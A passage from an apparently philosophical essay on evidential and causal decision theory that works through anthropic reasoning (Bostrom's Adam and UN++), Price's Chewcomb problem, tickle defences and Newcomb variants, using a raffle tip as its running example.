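Suppose instead that, if he doesn't make the plan, he will certainly have a child. Every future without the plan now contains two billion people, which makes it extremely surprising that he is one of the first two. A future with the plan contains only two people if the deer comes. The ordinary chance of a deer is one in 10,000, but under SSA this is still about 100,000 times more probable than being one of the first two of two billion. So he should be nearly sure that he will make the plan:

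| If Adam does not make the plan, he will | Credence in making the plan | Credence in the deer |
|---|---|---|
| stay childless | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| certainly have a child | 0.99999 | 0.99998 |

P(E given A) is 0.99999 in both rows. In the lower row, Adam expects the deer and expects to make the plan, so he easily satisfies the limit on P(A).

Even a small chance of staying childless greatly affects what Adam should believe. If he begins with a credence of one half in the plan, one in 20,000 in staying childless, and the rest in having a child anyway, he should end up thinking the plan and childlessness about equally likely. He can be confident of the plan only if he is surer that he won't stay childless than he is, on ordinary grounds, that no deer will come.

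Bostrom concludes that a set-up of this kind, such as UN++'s plan to enlarge humanity if gamma ray bursts occur, is about as unlikely as the coincidences it would produce. The same point qualifies this conclusion, which depends on a reasonable prospect of humanity staying small without the plan. With ten bursts and a thousandfold increase for each, a credence of one half in the plan falls to about 10⁻¹⁰ if humanity would otherwise stay at its present total. But if humanity would otherwise grow by a factor of 10³⁰ whatever happened, SSA implies that we should be nearly certain that UN++ will adopt the plan.

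### When credence may depart from the known chance

An agent who decides that E is likely after all has to explain why her credence differs from the chance. Lewis stated the Principal Principle in two forms, which Meacham, in *Autonomous Chances and the Conflicts Problem*, compares. Let X be any event and B the rest of the agent's evidence. One form is

P(X given B and that the chance of X is x) = x, provided B is admissible.

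The other has no such proviso. If T is the complete theory of chance for the world and H is its complete history up to now,

P(X given T and H) = the chance of X according to T and H.

Quantum Joe, the solitary observer whose device will probably produce ten thousand clones, seems to violate this. He knows everything relevant in T and H, which give a one-tenth chance of a 0, but SSA gives him a credence of about 0.999 in a 0. Bostrom replies that Joe also knows something that T and H do not contain. They include the fact that a man named Joe is the only observer so far, but not the fact that Joe would express by "I am that man". His credence in a 0 can be one tenth given T and H alone, and 0.999 given his own identity as well, without contradiction.

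Bostrom also gives a reason to expect such a gap. On Lewis's account, chances are concise summaries of patterns in local facts, and those facts are objective, so they don't include who anyone is. Evidence about who you are can therefore be inadmissible in the same way that a reliable report from the future is.

This shows that SSA and the Principal Principle are consistent, but not that being Joe is evidence about the device. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption will think it isn't evidence, and can keep a credence of one tenth without dropping either form of the principle. So the exception for inadmissible evidence removes an objection to Joe's belief, but the argument for that belief still depends entirely on SSA.

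Bostrom uses a revised principle, on which the credence should match the chance of X given T. The revision deals with a technical problem in accounts like Lewis's, which Meacham illustrates with a world that has just two coin tosses, one of which lands heads. If the chance of heads is the proportion of tosses that land heads, it is one half, so the chance of two heads is one quarter. But if both tosses had landed heads, the chance of heads would have been 1, so the original theory of chance gives some probability to its own falsehood. The revision does not affect Joe, whose credence should still be about one tenth if he has no inadmissible evidence.

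The raffle case is clearer if a fair coin chooses your route, because you then know the chance of A as well as the chance of E. Suppose a truthful seer has watched the whole evening in a crystal ball. She would have told you whether "you will win if and only if you go by the river" was true or false, and she tells you it is true. By the formula above, your credence that you will take the river path should be 1/10,000. Her report is inadmissible evidence about the coin, which you should now expect to send you along the road.

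Suppose instead that the organiser has secretly rigged the draw to match your coin. Your credence in the river path stays at one half, and your credence in winning rises to one half. Both credences match the chances, because rigging the draw has raised your chance of winning. You could also reach even odds without any change in the chances. Suppose the seer approaches people selectively, so that half of those who hear her true report will walk and win, and the other half will take the road and lose. If you know this, the fact that she approached you is inadmissible evidence about the draw.

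You are certain of the same sentence in all three stories, but whether it should make you expect a win also depends on how your informant came to tell you about it.

### What would have happened otherwise

A high P(E given A) does not imply that E would have happened if A had been done. Bostrom makes the point with UN++. Let A be the adoption of its plan and E the failure of every burst to happen, and suppose that so long a run of coincidences would count as something the plan had caused. According to Bostrom, these three claims are consistent:

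- We have strong reasons to believe that, if we adopt the plan, we will have stopped the bursts.
- We have strong reasons to believe that we are able to adopt the plan.
- If we don't adopt the plan, it is false that the bursts would have failed to happen if we had adopted it.

He therefore denies that the first two claims imply that we have strong reasons to believe we have the power to stop the bursts. Our ability to adopt the plan is no evidence that we have any unusual causal powers.

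Adam's P(E given A) depends on his place in history, but the counterfactual does not. Bostrom evaluates the counterfactual with a simplified version of Lewis's theory. We consider the possible world in which Adam makes the plan and which is otherwise most like the actual world in its laws and its history up to that moment, ignoring how similar the two are afterwards. If Adam in fact never made the plan and no deer was near the cave, the deer in that world are in the same places as before, and no law makes them respond to people's intentions, so he would have waited in vain.

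The same theory has a less obvious result if the plan seems to work. Suppose Adam makes it and a wounded deer limps past. In the most similar world in which he didn't make the plan, the deer was already on its way and still limps past. So Adam can be nearly certain that a deer will come if he makes the plan and that none will come if he doesn't, while also believing that, whichever he does, the other choice would have made no difference. These beliefs are consistent, but that leaves open which of the two should guide his choice.

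Adam could predict that later generations will think his method was bound to fail. If they will know everything he knows and more, perhaps he should adopt their opinion now. Bostrom answers that Adam does not know whether there will be later generations. If he knew there would be, he should set P(E given A) to zero, because under the plan he has descendants only if no deer comes.

### Whether deliberating agents have credences about their acts

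The limit on P(A) doesn't apply if an agent who is still deliberating has no credence in A. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both think she should not have one. Spohn argued in 1977 that such a credence plays no part in her decision, because she will choose the act she likes best however probable she thinks it is. He added that her betting odds can't measure it, because if someone offers her a bet on her own act, she decides whether the gain makes the act worth doing.

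Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, turns the point about betting into a different argument. Suppose you prefer the road to the river, and someone offers you a bet that pays $100 if you take the road. Since you choose the route, you should be willing to pay any price below $100, then take the road and collect. Your fair betting rate for the road is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, you are certain that you will take the road, and the river is no longer a serious possibility for you. The options you consider possible are then exactly the ones you consider acceptable, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Levi accepts that you could coherently have some other sort of credence about your act, but thinks it would be useless in deliberation.

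Hájek rejects the assumption that credences are betting rates. For example, he is confident every evening that he will fall asleep, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying and his credence would drop. Rabinowicz, who also examines the betting arguments critically in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, concludes that a bet can affect the event it concerns, so probabilities and betting rates are less closely connected than they first appear.

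Hájek also denies that a rational agent has to be certain she will choose rationally, and points out that someone who is certain to order red wine is still able to order white. He argues that a deliberating agent is uncertain what she will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. If you are choosing between two jobs and one employer raises the salary by $10,000, you naturally become more confident that you will take that job, even before you have decided. You might also learn the objective chance that you will choose an option, and the Principal Principle would then require a credence that Spohn and Levi prohibit.

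You could have a value for P(E given A) without having a credence in A. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes Frank Ramsey's view that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p, if p is something one is deciding whether to do. A ticket-holder could then use P(E given A) to calculate the value of the walk, and the limit on P(A) would not apply.

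If you are certain that you will win if and only if you take the river path, a credence in winning gives you a credence in taking that path. Under that solution, by Hájek's reasoning about his wife, you would then have to give up your credence in winning as soon as you began to think about your route. You could give yourself one chance in 10,000 of winning in the morning and be unable to assign the win any probability by the evening. This is hard to accept for an event with a known chance, so Hájek's view seems better here.

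The decision theorist James Joyce also accepts credences about one's own acts, but he adds the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, which says that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that his dispute with Levi is therefore mostly about words. Joyce counts as beliefs some states that Ramsey would have called intentions, and both sides agree that the agent need not defer to predictions of her choice. On either view, someone who calculates that she will almost certainly take the road is free to choose the river. If her P(E given A) is 0.9 and she firmly decides to walk, her credence in winning should rise to about 0.9. So the limit restricts what she can believe at any moment while she deliberates, but it isn't a reason to take the road.

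An agent's P(E given A) may also change while she deliberates. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Tereza is deciding whether to flee from Death, and her choice is evidence of where Death is waiting. Once she fully knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about Death's location, because those beliefs and desires connected the two. Her deliberation ends with a 0.474 probability that she flees, and both acts are then equally good. Such self-knowledge could weaken the link between you and a predictor who has studied you. It would not help Adam lose his belief in the deer, which depends on how many people his plan might lead to and not on his reasons for making it.

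*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes Joyce as saying that the reasoning "I am likely to A, so I should A" is always fallacious. He sees no need to prohibit credences about acts, because his version of the theory does not use an act's own probability to calculate its expected utility.

Bostrom's UN++ seems to be an exception. Suppose its leaders follow causal decision theory and would count a long run of missing bursts as an effect of the plan. If they expect to adopt the plan, they have reason to think they can stop the bursts, so they should adopt it. If they expect not to adopt it, they have reason to think they can't stop the bursts, so they shouldn't adopt it. Bostrom calls this a somewhat degenerate decision problem, in which they should choose whatever they first guess they will choose.

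The raffle can have the same structure. Suppose you can make your ticket win by walking if and only if you will in fact walk. Your credence that you have this ability then equals P(A), and CDT gives the walk an expected gain of $50,000 × P(A) − $20, which is positive if P(A) is above 0.0004. An undecided agent who lowered P(A) to 1/10,000 when she heard the tip would stay on the road, while one who started with a credence of 0.9 out of habit would set out for the river. Hájek notes more generally that when an agent's acts are correlated with the hypotheses about what her acts can cause, CDT seems to require credences about the acts. Her P(A) can then affect the recommendation indirectly, even though it doesn't appear in CDT's general formula.

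### Acts with almost no probability

If the agent responds to the limit by making P(A) tiny, she has to be careful about what she is supposing when she supposes that she does A. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an artificial agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two options and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it supposes that it takes the better option, it should conclude that the rays have damaged it, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. The better option may then look worse than it is, and an agent that follows EDT may choose the worse one.

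This can happen without extreme numbers. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of one in a billion to choosing the better option by its normal reasoning, and one in a million to a cosmic ray making it do so. If it takes that option, a ray is a thousand times more likely than normal reasoning to be the explanation. Or suppose you have lowered your credence in choosing the river path to 1/10,000, but a flood closes the road one evening in a thousand. If you take the river path, a flood has probably forced you to. Your P(E given A) is now mainly about evenings with floods, and your friend's record may be no evidence about those.

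If an act A has probability zero, the usual definition gives P(E given A) no value, because it requires dividing by zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, under an accurate enough description of a deterministic world, every act except the one the agent will take has probability zero. Making the agent artificially uncertain about its own behaviour would restore a value, but they think this is unsatisfactory. The agent needs to know what the act would achieve, and the conditional probability could still reflect what would make the agent act out of character instead.

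The usual formula for EDT leaves out acts to which the agent assigns probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) observe in *Functional Decision Theory* that an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem who is certain that she will take both boxes, or certain that she will take only the opaque one, will therefore do so. They credit Spohn with the general point that extreme enough beliefs about her own acts can make such an agent do anything, whatever else she knows. CDT avoids this in Newcomb's problem because it recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to do.

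Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them as ratios. P(E given A) can then have a value even when P(A) is zero or undefined. For instance, the probability of A given A should be 1 even for an agent who has no credence in A. On this approach, someone who is certain that she will take the road can consistently give winning a credence of 1/10,000 and put P(E given A) at 0.9. But she can't calculate the 0.9 from her credences in what will actually happen, because she is certain that she won't walk by the river. The 0.9 has to come from her beliefs about how her friend knows the result and whether that knowledge would extend to a walk by the river.

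## The case for acting on the evidence

Suppose you have thought about how your friend could know the result, and you still put P(E given A) at 0.9. Followers of EDT think you should do A if E is likely given A on your total evidence and E is worth enough to you to outweigh the drawbacks of A. On their view, you don't have to find a causal route from your walk to the draw. The odds of one in ten thousand also don't count separately against the walk, because you already allowed for them when you arrived at 0.9.

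The stakes determine how high P(E given A) has to be. If the walk costs you $20 and the prize is $50,000, the river is the better choice once your credence in winning is more than 0.0004 higher given the river than given the road. Even the weaker tip from earlier, which left you just under 1 percent confident of winning if you walked, would make the walk worth about $470.

The philosopher Michael Dummett defended this attitude in 1954 with an example that Price and Liu revive. He imagines finding that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. A sceptic tells him that the envelope either already contains a bill or doesn't, so saying the word is useless. Dummett replies that saying "Click!" is good evidence that there is no bill, and that he can produce this evidence himself. He thinks it would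 be rational to do so if he really had strong grounds for believing in the regularity. Price and Liu charge him tuppence for each "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem because keeping quiet would save him tuppence whatever the envelope contained, and they presume he would still pay.

### The Chewcomb problem

In Price's central example, God offers you a bet on the toss of a fair coin. A bet on heads pays $100 if the coin lands heads, a bet on tails pays $50 if it lands tails, and a wrong bet costs you nothing. Then Satan, who you believe is truthful, tells you that the coin is indeed fair, but that when you bet on it, it lands tails about 99 percent of the time. You expect to play many times. Price calls this the Chewcomb problem, short for "chancy Newcomb".

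| | Expected payout by the chances | Expected payout by Satan's tip |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

The tip matters even more if you can lose money. Suppose that a bet on tails wins $50 if the coin lands tails and loses $100 if it lands heads, and that you are free to decline. The bet is then worth:

- by the chances: 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $100 = −$25
- by the tip: 0.99 × $50 − 0.01 × $100 = $48.50

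Price thinks that you should follow the tip and that Lewis, a committed two-boxer, had already accepted the reason for doing so. Satan's tip is what Lewis calls inadmissible evidence. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis considers a coin that you are quite sure is fair, although it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. Your credence in heads should still be one half, because the record could matter only by changing your mind about the chance. But Lewis later called it an "obvious blunder" to keep a credence of one half if you know that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses.

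Price raises a difficulty for Lewis by comparing two versions of the free bet. If you have to bet, Satan's tip gives tails a probability of 0.99, and CDT recommends tails. If you may also decline, you learn only that tails is 99 percent likely given that you bet. Lewis's formula uses unconditional credences, so Price thinks Lewis has to go back to a credence of one half and bet on heads. But it would be very odd to switch from tails to heads because you can now refuse free money. Lewis could avoid the switch by betting on heads in both versions, which ignores good evidence about the coin, or on tails in both, which seems to abandon his own rule.

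This argument is slightly weaker than it looks, because the agent's unconditional credence in tails need not be one half. If her credence that she will bet is b, her credence in tails is 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b). Tails is then the better bet under Lewis's formula whenever b is above about 0.34, and she should be nearly certain that she will accept a free bet. So a causal decision theorist who allows credences about her own acts can choose tails in both versions.

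She has more trouble with the bet that can lose $100, because her formula now makes betting worth −$25 + $73.50b. As with UN++'s plan, what she should do depends on what she expects to do. EDT gives the same answer whatever she expects. She could instead follow Lewis's separate treatment of chancy outcomes, in which the only relevant hypothesis is that the coin is fair however she acts. But Price points out that she would still have to decide whether to value the bet by the chances or by the tip.

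### What Price concludes about causation

Price compares two-boxers to an imaginary hardliner about chance, who believes the tip about the coin but still bets on heads. When others get rich by betting on tails, the hardliner says the game rewards irrationality. Almost everyone would find this absurd. Price thinks two-boxers treat causation the same way, and that anyone who follows the tip about the coin should explain why evidence may overrule chance but not causation. Lewis said that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain rational credence. Price asks for a similar account of why causation should constrain rational choice.

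Price's own proposal borrows from Ned Hall. Hall thinks a reliable crystal ball would show that the chances are not what you thought, whereas Lewis thinks it would give you a reason to depart from them. They would place the same bets, so Price thinks the difference is largely a matter of taste, and that we have the same choice about causation. On the view he calls EviCausalism, B depends causally on A if an expert judge of evidence, considering the agent's situation as she deliberates, would give B a different probability on the supposition that she does A. Taking one box then causes the million to be there, so CDT recommends it. Price thinks anyone who keeps the ordinary notion of causation should instead accept that CDT has exceptions.

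In the raffle, then, your walk either causes your win in an unusual way or is an exception to the rule that rational choice follows causation. You should walk by the river either way. Dummett tried both descriptions. In 1954 he called the effect of "Click!" quasi-causation, and by 1964 he was writing about backwards causation.

Price and Liu turn this choice of words into a dilemma for causalists. If a causalist defines causation by an independent criterion, such as that causes never come later than their effects, she has to explain why a rational person should always respect that criterion, even when saying "Click!" reliably saves him money. If she instead defines causes as whatever it is rational to use as a means to an end, she can't appeal to causation to settle a dispute about which choice is rational.

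Price recognises, however, that the coin differs from the boxes in an important way. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have got nothing by betting on heads or by declining. A one-boxer who finds a million would, on the usual view, have had another $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. So one can follow Satan's tip about the coin and still be a two-boxer. The raffle is like the boxes in this respect, since the road saves you $20 whether or not your ticket wins.

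Price replies that, contrary to the usual view, the one-boxer would have found only $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. This reply depends on his account of causation, so the Chewcomb bet alone does not show that you should walk by the river, though it does show that a known chance of one in ten thousand needn't fix your credence in winning. His reply is easier to accept for a raffle than for boxes that somebody filled yesterday, because the draw takes place after your walk and there may be no fact about who would have won if you had gone the other way.

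### Controlling what you cannot cause

Carlsmith rejected Adam's apparent power over the deer, but he thinks people can control some things they cannot cause. In his main example, you are a deterministic artificial agent that cares only about its own money, and a perfect copy of you receives exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. The copy is too far away for any signal from you to reach it before it chooses.

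CDT recommends taking the thousand, because nothing you do affects the copy's choice. But barring a malfunction, the two of you will choose alike, so you will each get either a million or a thousand. Suppose you are initially 99 percent sure that the copy will take the thousand. Under CDT, sending the million is then worth $10,000 to you and taking the thousand is worth $11,000. Carlsmith objects that you should not expect $10,000 if you send the million, since the copy will send a million too.

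He describes this as control because you can make the copy write any word on its whiteboard by writing it on yours. This control also extends to the past. If somebody made the copy on Monday and you choose on Friday, the state you shared on Monday already determined what you would do. Your choice settles what that state was always going to produce, but doesn't change it.

He accepts such control only where it works. For Newcomb's problem, he imagines practising with play money for as long as you like. You try changing your mind at the last minute and following arbitrary rules, but the opaque box is still full exactly when you take it alone. He thinks you would eventually feel that you could decide what the box contained. The feeling is weaker if the correlation holds only when you choose for certain reasons, but he would still rely on the correlation if it held with real money at stake. By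 contrast, you can't improve the result of yesterday's election by writing a better headline across the newspaper, since you know where the headline came from.

You can't practise for the raffle as you could for Newcomb's problem, because you have only one tip about one draw. Price proposes a different test, in which a random device decides what each person does. If a predictor can foresee even the device's output, the people the device assigns to one box will be much richer than those it assigns to two, and Price assumes that causalists would agree about this. If the device tells people whether to smoke, the smokers and the abstainers will carry the cancer gene equally often. Price would therefore take one box from such a predictor, but the gene would not lead him to give up smoking. He would also take both boxes from a predictor who only extrapolated from people's psychology, because such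 a predictor couldn't foresee random choices. He admits that the test can mislead if some hidden cause affects the device too.

### Managing the news

Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". On this view, a follower of EDT is like someone who avoids the doctor so as not to hear a diagnosis. She picks the act that would be the best news about the world, even if the act does nothing to improve it. To a causalist, paying $20 to walk by the river looks like a good example.

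Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it. Functional decision theory, a policy-based theory, also recommends taking one box, and it gives no weight to the news value of doing so. It evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure and treats an accurate predictor's forecast as depending on the output. So taking one box doesn't by itself show that an agent is managing the news.

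The smoking gene case looks like better evidence for the charge. The usual reply, called the tickle defence, is that a smoker has already learned about her genes from her desire to smoke. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people carry a gene that makes them crave cigarettes and affects smoking only through that craving.

| | Smokers | Share of smokers with the gene | Abstainers | Share of abstainers with the gene |
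|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 74% | 500 | 26% |
| People with the craving | 450 | 80% | 50 | 80% |
| People without the craving | 50 | 20% | 450 | 20% |

Across the whole population, smokers are more likely to carry the gene. But you know whether you have the craving. If you do, the probability that you carry the gene is 80 percent whether or not you smoke, so EDT allows you to smoke.

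Not everyone will notice a craving, so the philosopher Ellery Eells offered a more general version, known as the metatickle defence. He argued that a common cause can affect a deliberate choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Let C be the common cause and T a full description of those beliefs and desires. Then

P(A given T and C) = P(A given T and not-C)

and it follows that P(C given A and T) = P(C given T). For an agent who knows T, doing A is no further evidence about C. The same reasoning would lead a follower of EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor had relied only on what the agent now knows about herself.

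Real people rarely know their own minds this well. Skyrms therefore modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which an agent repeatedly treats her current inclination as evidence. If she leans towards taking one box, she becomes more confident that the million is there, and taking both begins to look better. Huttegger developed this into a version of EDT that recommends taking both boxes. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, this result holds however the agent's self-knowledge grows as she deliberates. But when Tereza is deciding whether to flee from Death, the outcome depends on how her self-knowledge grows, and EDT agrees with CDT only under further assumptions that the paper argues are questionable.

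Price thinks there is a more direct reason to ignore many correlations. If an agent hears a prediction of her own act while she is still deciding, she can make it false. So she can't treat her act as correlated with anything she could find out before she decides. If Eve turned over the top card and saw the four of clubs, she could still resolve to have a child unless the card was the queen of spades. The raffle tip survives this objection only if you can't learn the result before you decide. If your friend also told you that you were going to lose, you could walk by the river anyway and prove her wrong about the link. Price is unsure whether Newcomb's problem would still involve a real choice if both boxes were transparent.

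The tickle defence helps with a rare event only if the link to your act runs through your own psychology:

| Source of the link between A and E | Does knowing your own inclination remove it? | Does it survive if a coin picks your act? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone predicted your route from your habits and rigged the draw | Yes, if you know everything they relied on | No |
| Your friend has seen the future | No | Yes |
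| A truthful stranger writes to you only if "you will win if and only if you go by the river" is true | No | Yes, among people who get the letter |
| Adam's plan would lead to an enormous population unless a deer comes | No | Yes, if SSA is correct |

A follower of EDT can therefore justify smoking, but she can't use the same defence to justify staying off the river path if her friend has a crystal ball.

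### Acts that make no difference

The tickle is one example of a more general method that Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls conditioning on confounders. A confounder is a variable, such as the gene, that produces a misleading correlation between an act and an outcome. Sophisticated followers of EDT hold such variables fixed before comparing their options. Vassend argues that this doesn't help when the best option doesn't influence the outcome.

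The difficulty arises because the overall probability of an outcome is a weighted average of its probabilities given each option. Suppose a patient has a 60 percent chance of recovery without treatment, and the only available drug would reduce it to 40 percent. A doctor who is equally likely to prescribe the drug or do nothing has a 50 percent credence in recovery. Doing nothing has no influence on the patient, but by EDT's measure it counts in favour of recovery, because recovery is 60 percent likely given that the doctor does nothing. If doing nothing were neutral, the drug would have to be neutral too, since the two conditional probabilities must average to the overall one. This is still true when a confounder is held fixed.

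Under EDT, the doctor should still do nothing, which is the right choice. Vassend objects that a theory of rational action should also capture the reasons for a choice, including the judgement that an act is best even though it makes no difference. An evidentialist might answer that the theory only has to rank the options, not explain where the probabilities come from. Vassend replies that if both theories allow any justification for their probabilities, no difference between them remains.

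This objection matters less for the raffle than for medicine. If you might take the river path, EDT treats taking the road as bad news about your ticket, even though taking it leaves the ticket with its ordinary chance of winning. That may seem a strange way to describe the road, but it doesn't change which route has the higher expected value on the evidence.

### Paying for a less alarming signal

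A case that Isaacs and Levinstein call Torture is a more serious threat. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and hide the result from John. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell, where a light flashes once per round. The light is normally red with 90 percent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 percent if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that the light will be red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

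The figures below are for a version in which one flash is bright and the other dim, in random order. John therefore never has exactly the same experience twice, and the main theories of self-locating belief imply the same conclusion for him. He now sees a red light.

| John's choice | Average number of red flashes if tails | Average number of red flashes if heads | Credence in torture on seeing red |
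|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.900 |
| Always pay | 1.89 | 0.29 | 0.867 |

Paying adds an average of 0.09 red flashes whether the coin landed heads or tails, so it makes a red flash slightly weaker evidence of tails. If John would give a dollar or two to reduce his risk of torture by three percentage points, he should pay according to EDT. But the kidnappers torture half of the people who pay and half of those who don't. Paying only makes the signal less alarming, so under both CDT and functional decision theory he should keep his money.

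Self-knowledge doesn't help here, because the correlation depends on what John does in each round, not on what made him want to do it. Isaacs and Levinstein mention one possible way out, which is to let the agent choose only an act she would still approve of after deciding on it. They admit that this rule would probably change EDT's verdict, but they distrust such rules because they sometimes prohibit every option. They also think a well-known blackmail case, in which EDT recommends paying, supports their charge, though less clearly because it requires an exotic predictor.

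Lazy Adam's position is much like John's. SSA implies that he should expect a deer, but ten thousand Adams in separate worlds would see only about one deer between them, whether they made the plan or not. A follower of EDT who accepts SSA should make the plan anyway, if a deer is worth more to him than the trouble of making it. Carlsmith would refuse because the plan doesn't work, and the Torture case suggests that he is right.

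The same objection doesn't apply to the raffle if your friend has really seen the result. If ten thousand people walked by the river on tips as reliable as hers, each before a different raffle, about nine thousand of them would win. They would have gained more than good news, unless they would also have won if they had taken the road.

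## The case for acting only on what the choice causes

Causal decision theorists think that those nine thousand winners would also have won if they had taken the road. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives an example, adapted from Dorothy Edgington, that makes this easier to believe. Just before a lottery draw, someone offers to sell you ticket 17. You decline, and 17 wins. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, even though the draw came later and was random. We hold the winning number fixed because buying a ticket has no influence on it. But if the company had used a different machine, 17 might not have won.

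Your route home, like buying the ticket, has no influence on the draw. If you walk by the river and win, you should think that your ticket would have won anyway and that you wasted the extra hour. If you take the road and lose, you should think that you would also have lost if you had walked by the river.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, makes a similar point with two boxes that always contain equal amounts. A predictor put $100 in each if he foresaw you would take the left one, and $10 in each if he foresaw you would take the right one. You are certain he was correct. Under EDT, the left box is worth $100 and the right $10, so a follower of EDT would pay up to $90 to take the left one. Under CDT, neither choice is better. Gallow asks us to imagine watching a friend make this choice when we can see into the boxes. Whatever amount we see, a friend who pays $90 for the left box is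 wasting the money, because the right box contains the same amount.

Gallow thinks we go wrong by confusing control over what to believe with control over the world. As you lean towards the left box, it becomes rational to expect $100, but leaning doesn't put any money in the box. An evidentialist might answer, correctly, that anyone who sees $10 in both boxes also knows that you are about to take the right one, so there is no friend who pays $90 and finds $10. But this doesn't show that the $90 would buy anything.

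On the causal answer, the question about E is whether it would be less likely if you didn't do A, not just whether A would cause it. Kment describes a button that you can press before 8 p.m. to make the world better the next morning. If you don't press yours, Mary will certainly press hers later with the same effect. Pressing your button would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it, because the improvement will come anyway. Similarly, even if walking by the river made the organiser rig the draw in your favour, the walk would be pointless if she would have rigged it that way anyway.

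CDT's advantage is clearest when a correlation comes from the selection of evidence. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes Muggsy, who lives on a planet where two different genes make people short. One also makes them smoke and the other also gives them lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Muggsy knows that he is short and is afraid of cancer. If he doesn't smoke, he is less likely to have the smoking gene, so the cancer gene becomes a more probable explanation of his height. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke, even though he would dislike it.

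The tickle defence may help Muggsy, who might learn all he can about the smoking gene from his lack of desire to smoke. It doesn't help with the truthful stranger, who writes to a ticket-holder only if she will either take the river route and win or take the road and lose. Her route and the draw both affect whether he writes, just as both genes affect Muggsy's height. If a ticket-holder who gets the letter had taken the other route, the draw would have been the same and the stranger would not have written.

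### When the choice is evidence of a power

CDT's advice is less simple if doing A would show that the agent can influence E. Bostrom finds this in the case of UN++, the world government that plans to enlarge humanity enormously if any of a series of gamma ray bursts happens. If even a long run of bursts failing to happen would not count as an effect of the plan, followers of CDT should reject the plan, because it has drawbacks and achieves nothing. If such a run would count as an effect, UN++ has to decide without knowing whether it can stop the bursts.

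Let h be the harm the bursts would do, c the cost of adopting the plan, and q the leaders' credence that they have the power. For simplicity, suppose the plan either stops every burst or does nothing. Adopting it is then worth qh − c more than not adopting it, so CDT recommends the plan if q > c/h.

The value of q depends on how likely the leaders think they are to adopt the plan. With ten bursts and a thousandfold increase in population for each, SSA gives a credence of about 0.91 that none will happen if they adopt it. If they don't adopt it, they should think it would have failed. So q = 0.91 × P(A). The table assumes that the plan's downside is a tenth as large as the harm it is meant to prevent.

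| P(A), the leaders' credence that they will adopt the plan | q, their credence in the power | Value of adopting under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.09h |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | about 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | +0.36h |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | +0.80h |

If P(A) starts a little above 0.11, the leaders have a reason to adopt the plan, and that reason gets stronger as they come to expect to adopt it. If P(A) starts a little below 0.11, the same process leads them to refuse. Under EDT, the plan is worth about +0.81h whatever they expect to do.

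SSA can also determine the initial value of P(A), because the leaders' place in history is evidence about whether they will adopt the plan. If humanity would stay at its present size without the plan, P(A) is so low that CDT recommends refusing unless the bursts would be about ten billion times as bad as carrying out the plan. If, without the plan, humanity would grow just as large whatever happened, P(A) is close to 1 and CDT recommends the plan. So the leaders would have to estimate how many people would be born without the plan before deciding whether to use it against gamma ray bursts, unless they may ignore all such evidence about their own choice.

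Gallow discusses a simpler case in which your fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever of two cities she predicted you would visit. CDT recommends going wherever you think you are more likely to go. Gallow considers this a fault, because expecting to do one thing should not by itself make it irrational to do another. But he thinks CDT is right about the value of each choice. Whichever city you go to, you will find the cake and know that the other city had none.

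The leaders of UN++ could say something similar. They should think the plan has probably saved their settlements if they adopt it, and that it would have done nothing if they refuse. The cases differ, though, because the two cities offer the same cake, whereas one of UN++'s choices probably goes with no bursts and the other with nine bursts out of ten. CDT gives the leaders no reason to prefer the first of these situations, since in the second they could never have avoided the bursts.

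### Choices that undermine themselves

In an appendix on what he calls the Meta-Newcomb problem, Bostrom again leaves the agent unsure whether her choice has any influence, but reverses the effect of her expectations. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take B alone or both. About half the time, the Predictor has already filled B if and only if he predicted that you would take it alone. Otherwise he waits to see what you take, and then fills B if and only if you took it alone. A Metapredictor, who is excellent at predicting both of you, truthfully tells you that one of these two things is the case:

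- You will take both boxes, and the Predictor will act after you choose.
- You will take only B, and the Predictor has already acted.

An evidentialist takes only B and expects a million. If a follower of CDT also expects to take only B, she should think the money is already there and she could safely take A as well. But if she expects to take both, she should think the Predictor is waiting to see what she does, which gives her an ordinary causal reason to take only B.

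Let a be her credence that she will take both boxes. If neither predictor ever makes a mistake, taking only B is worth $1,000,000 to her whatever a is, and taking both is worth $1,000a + $1,001,000(1 − a).

| a | Take only B | Take both |
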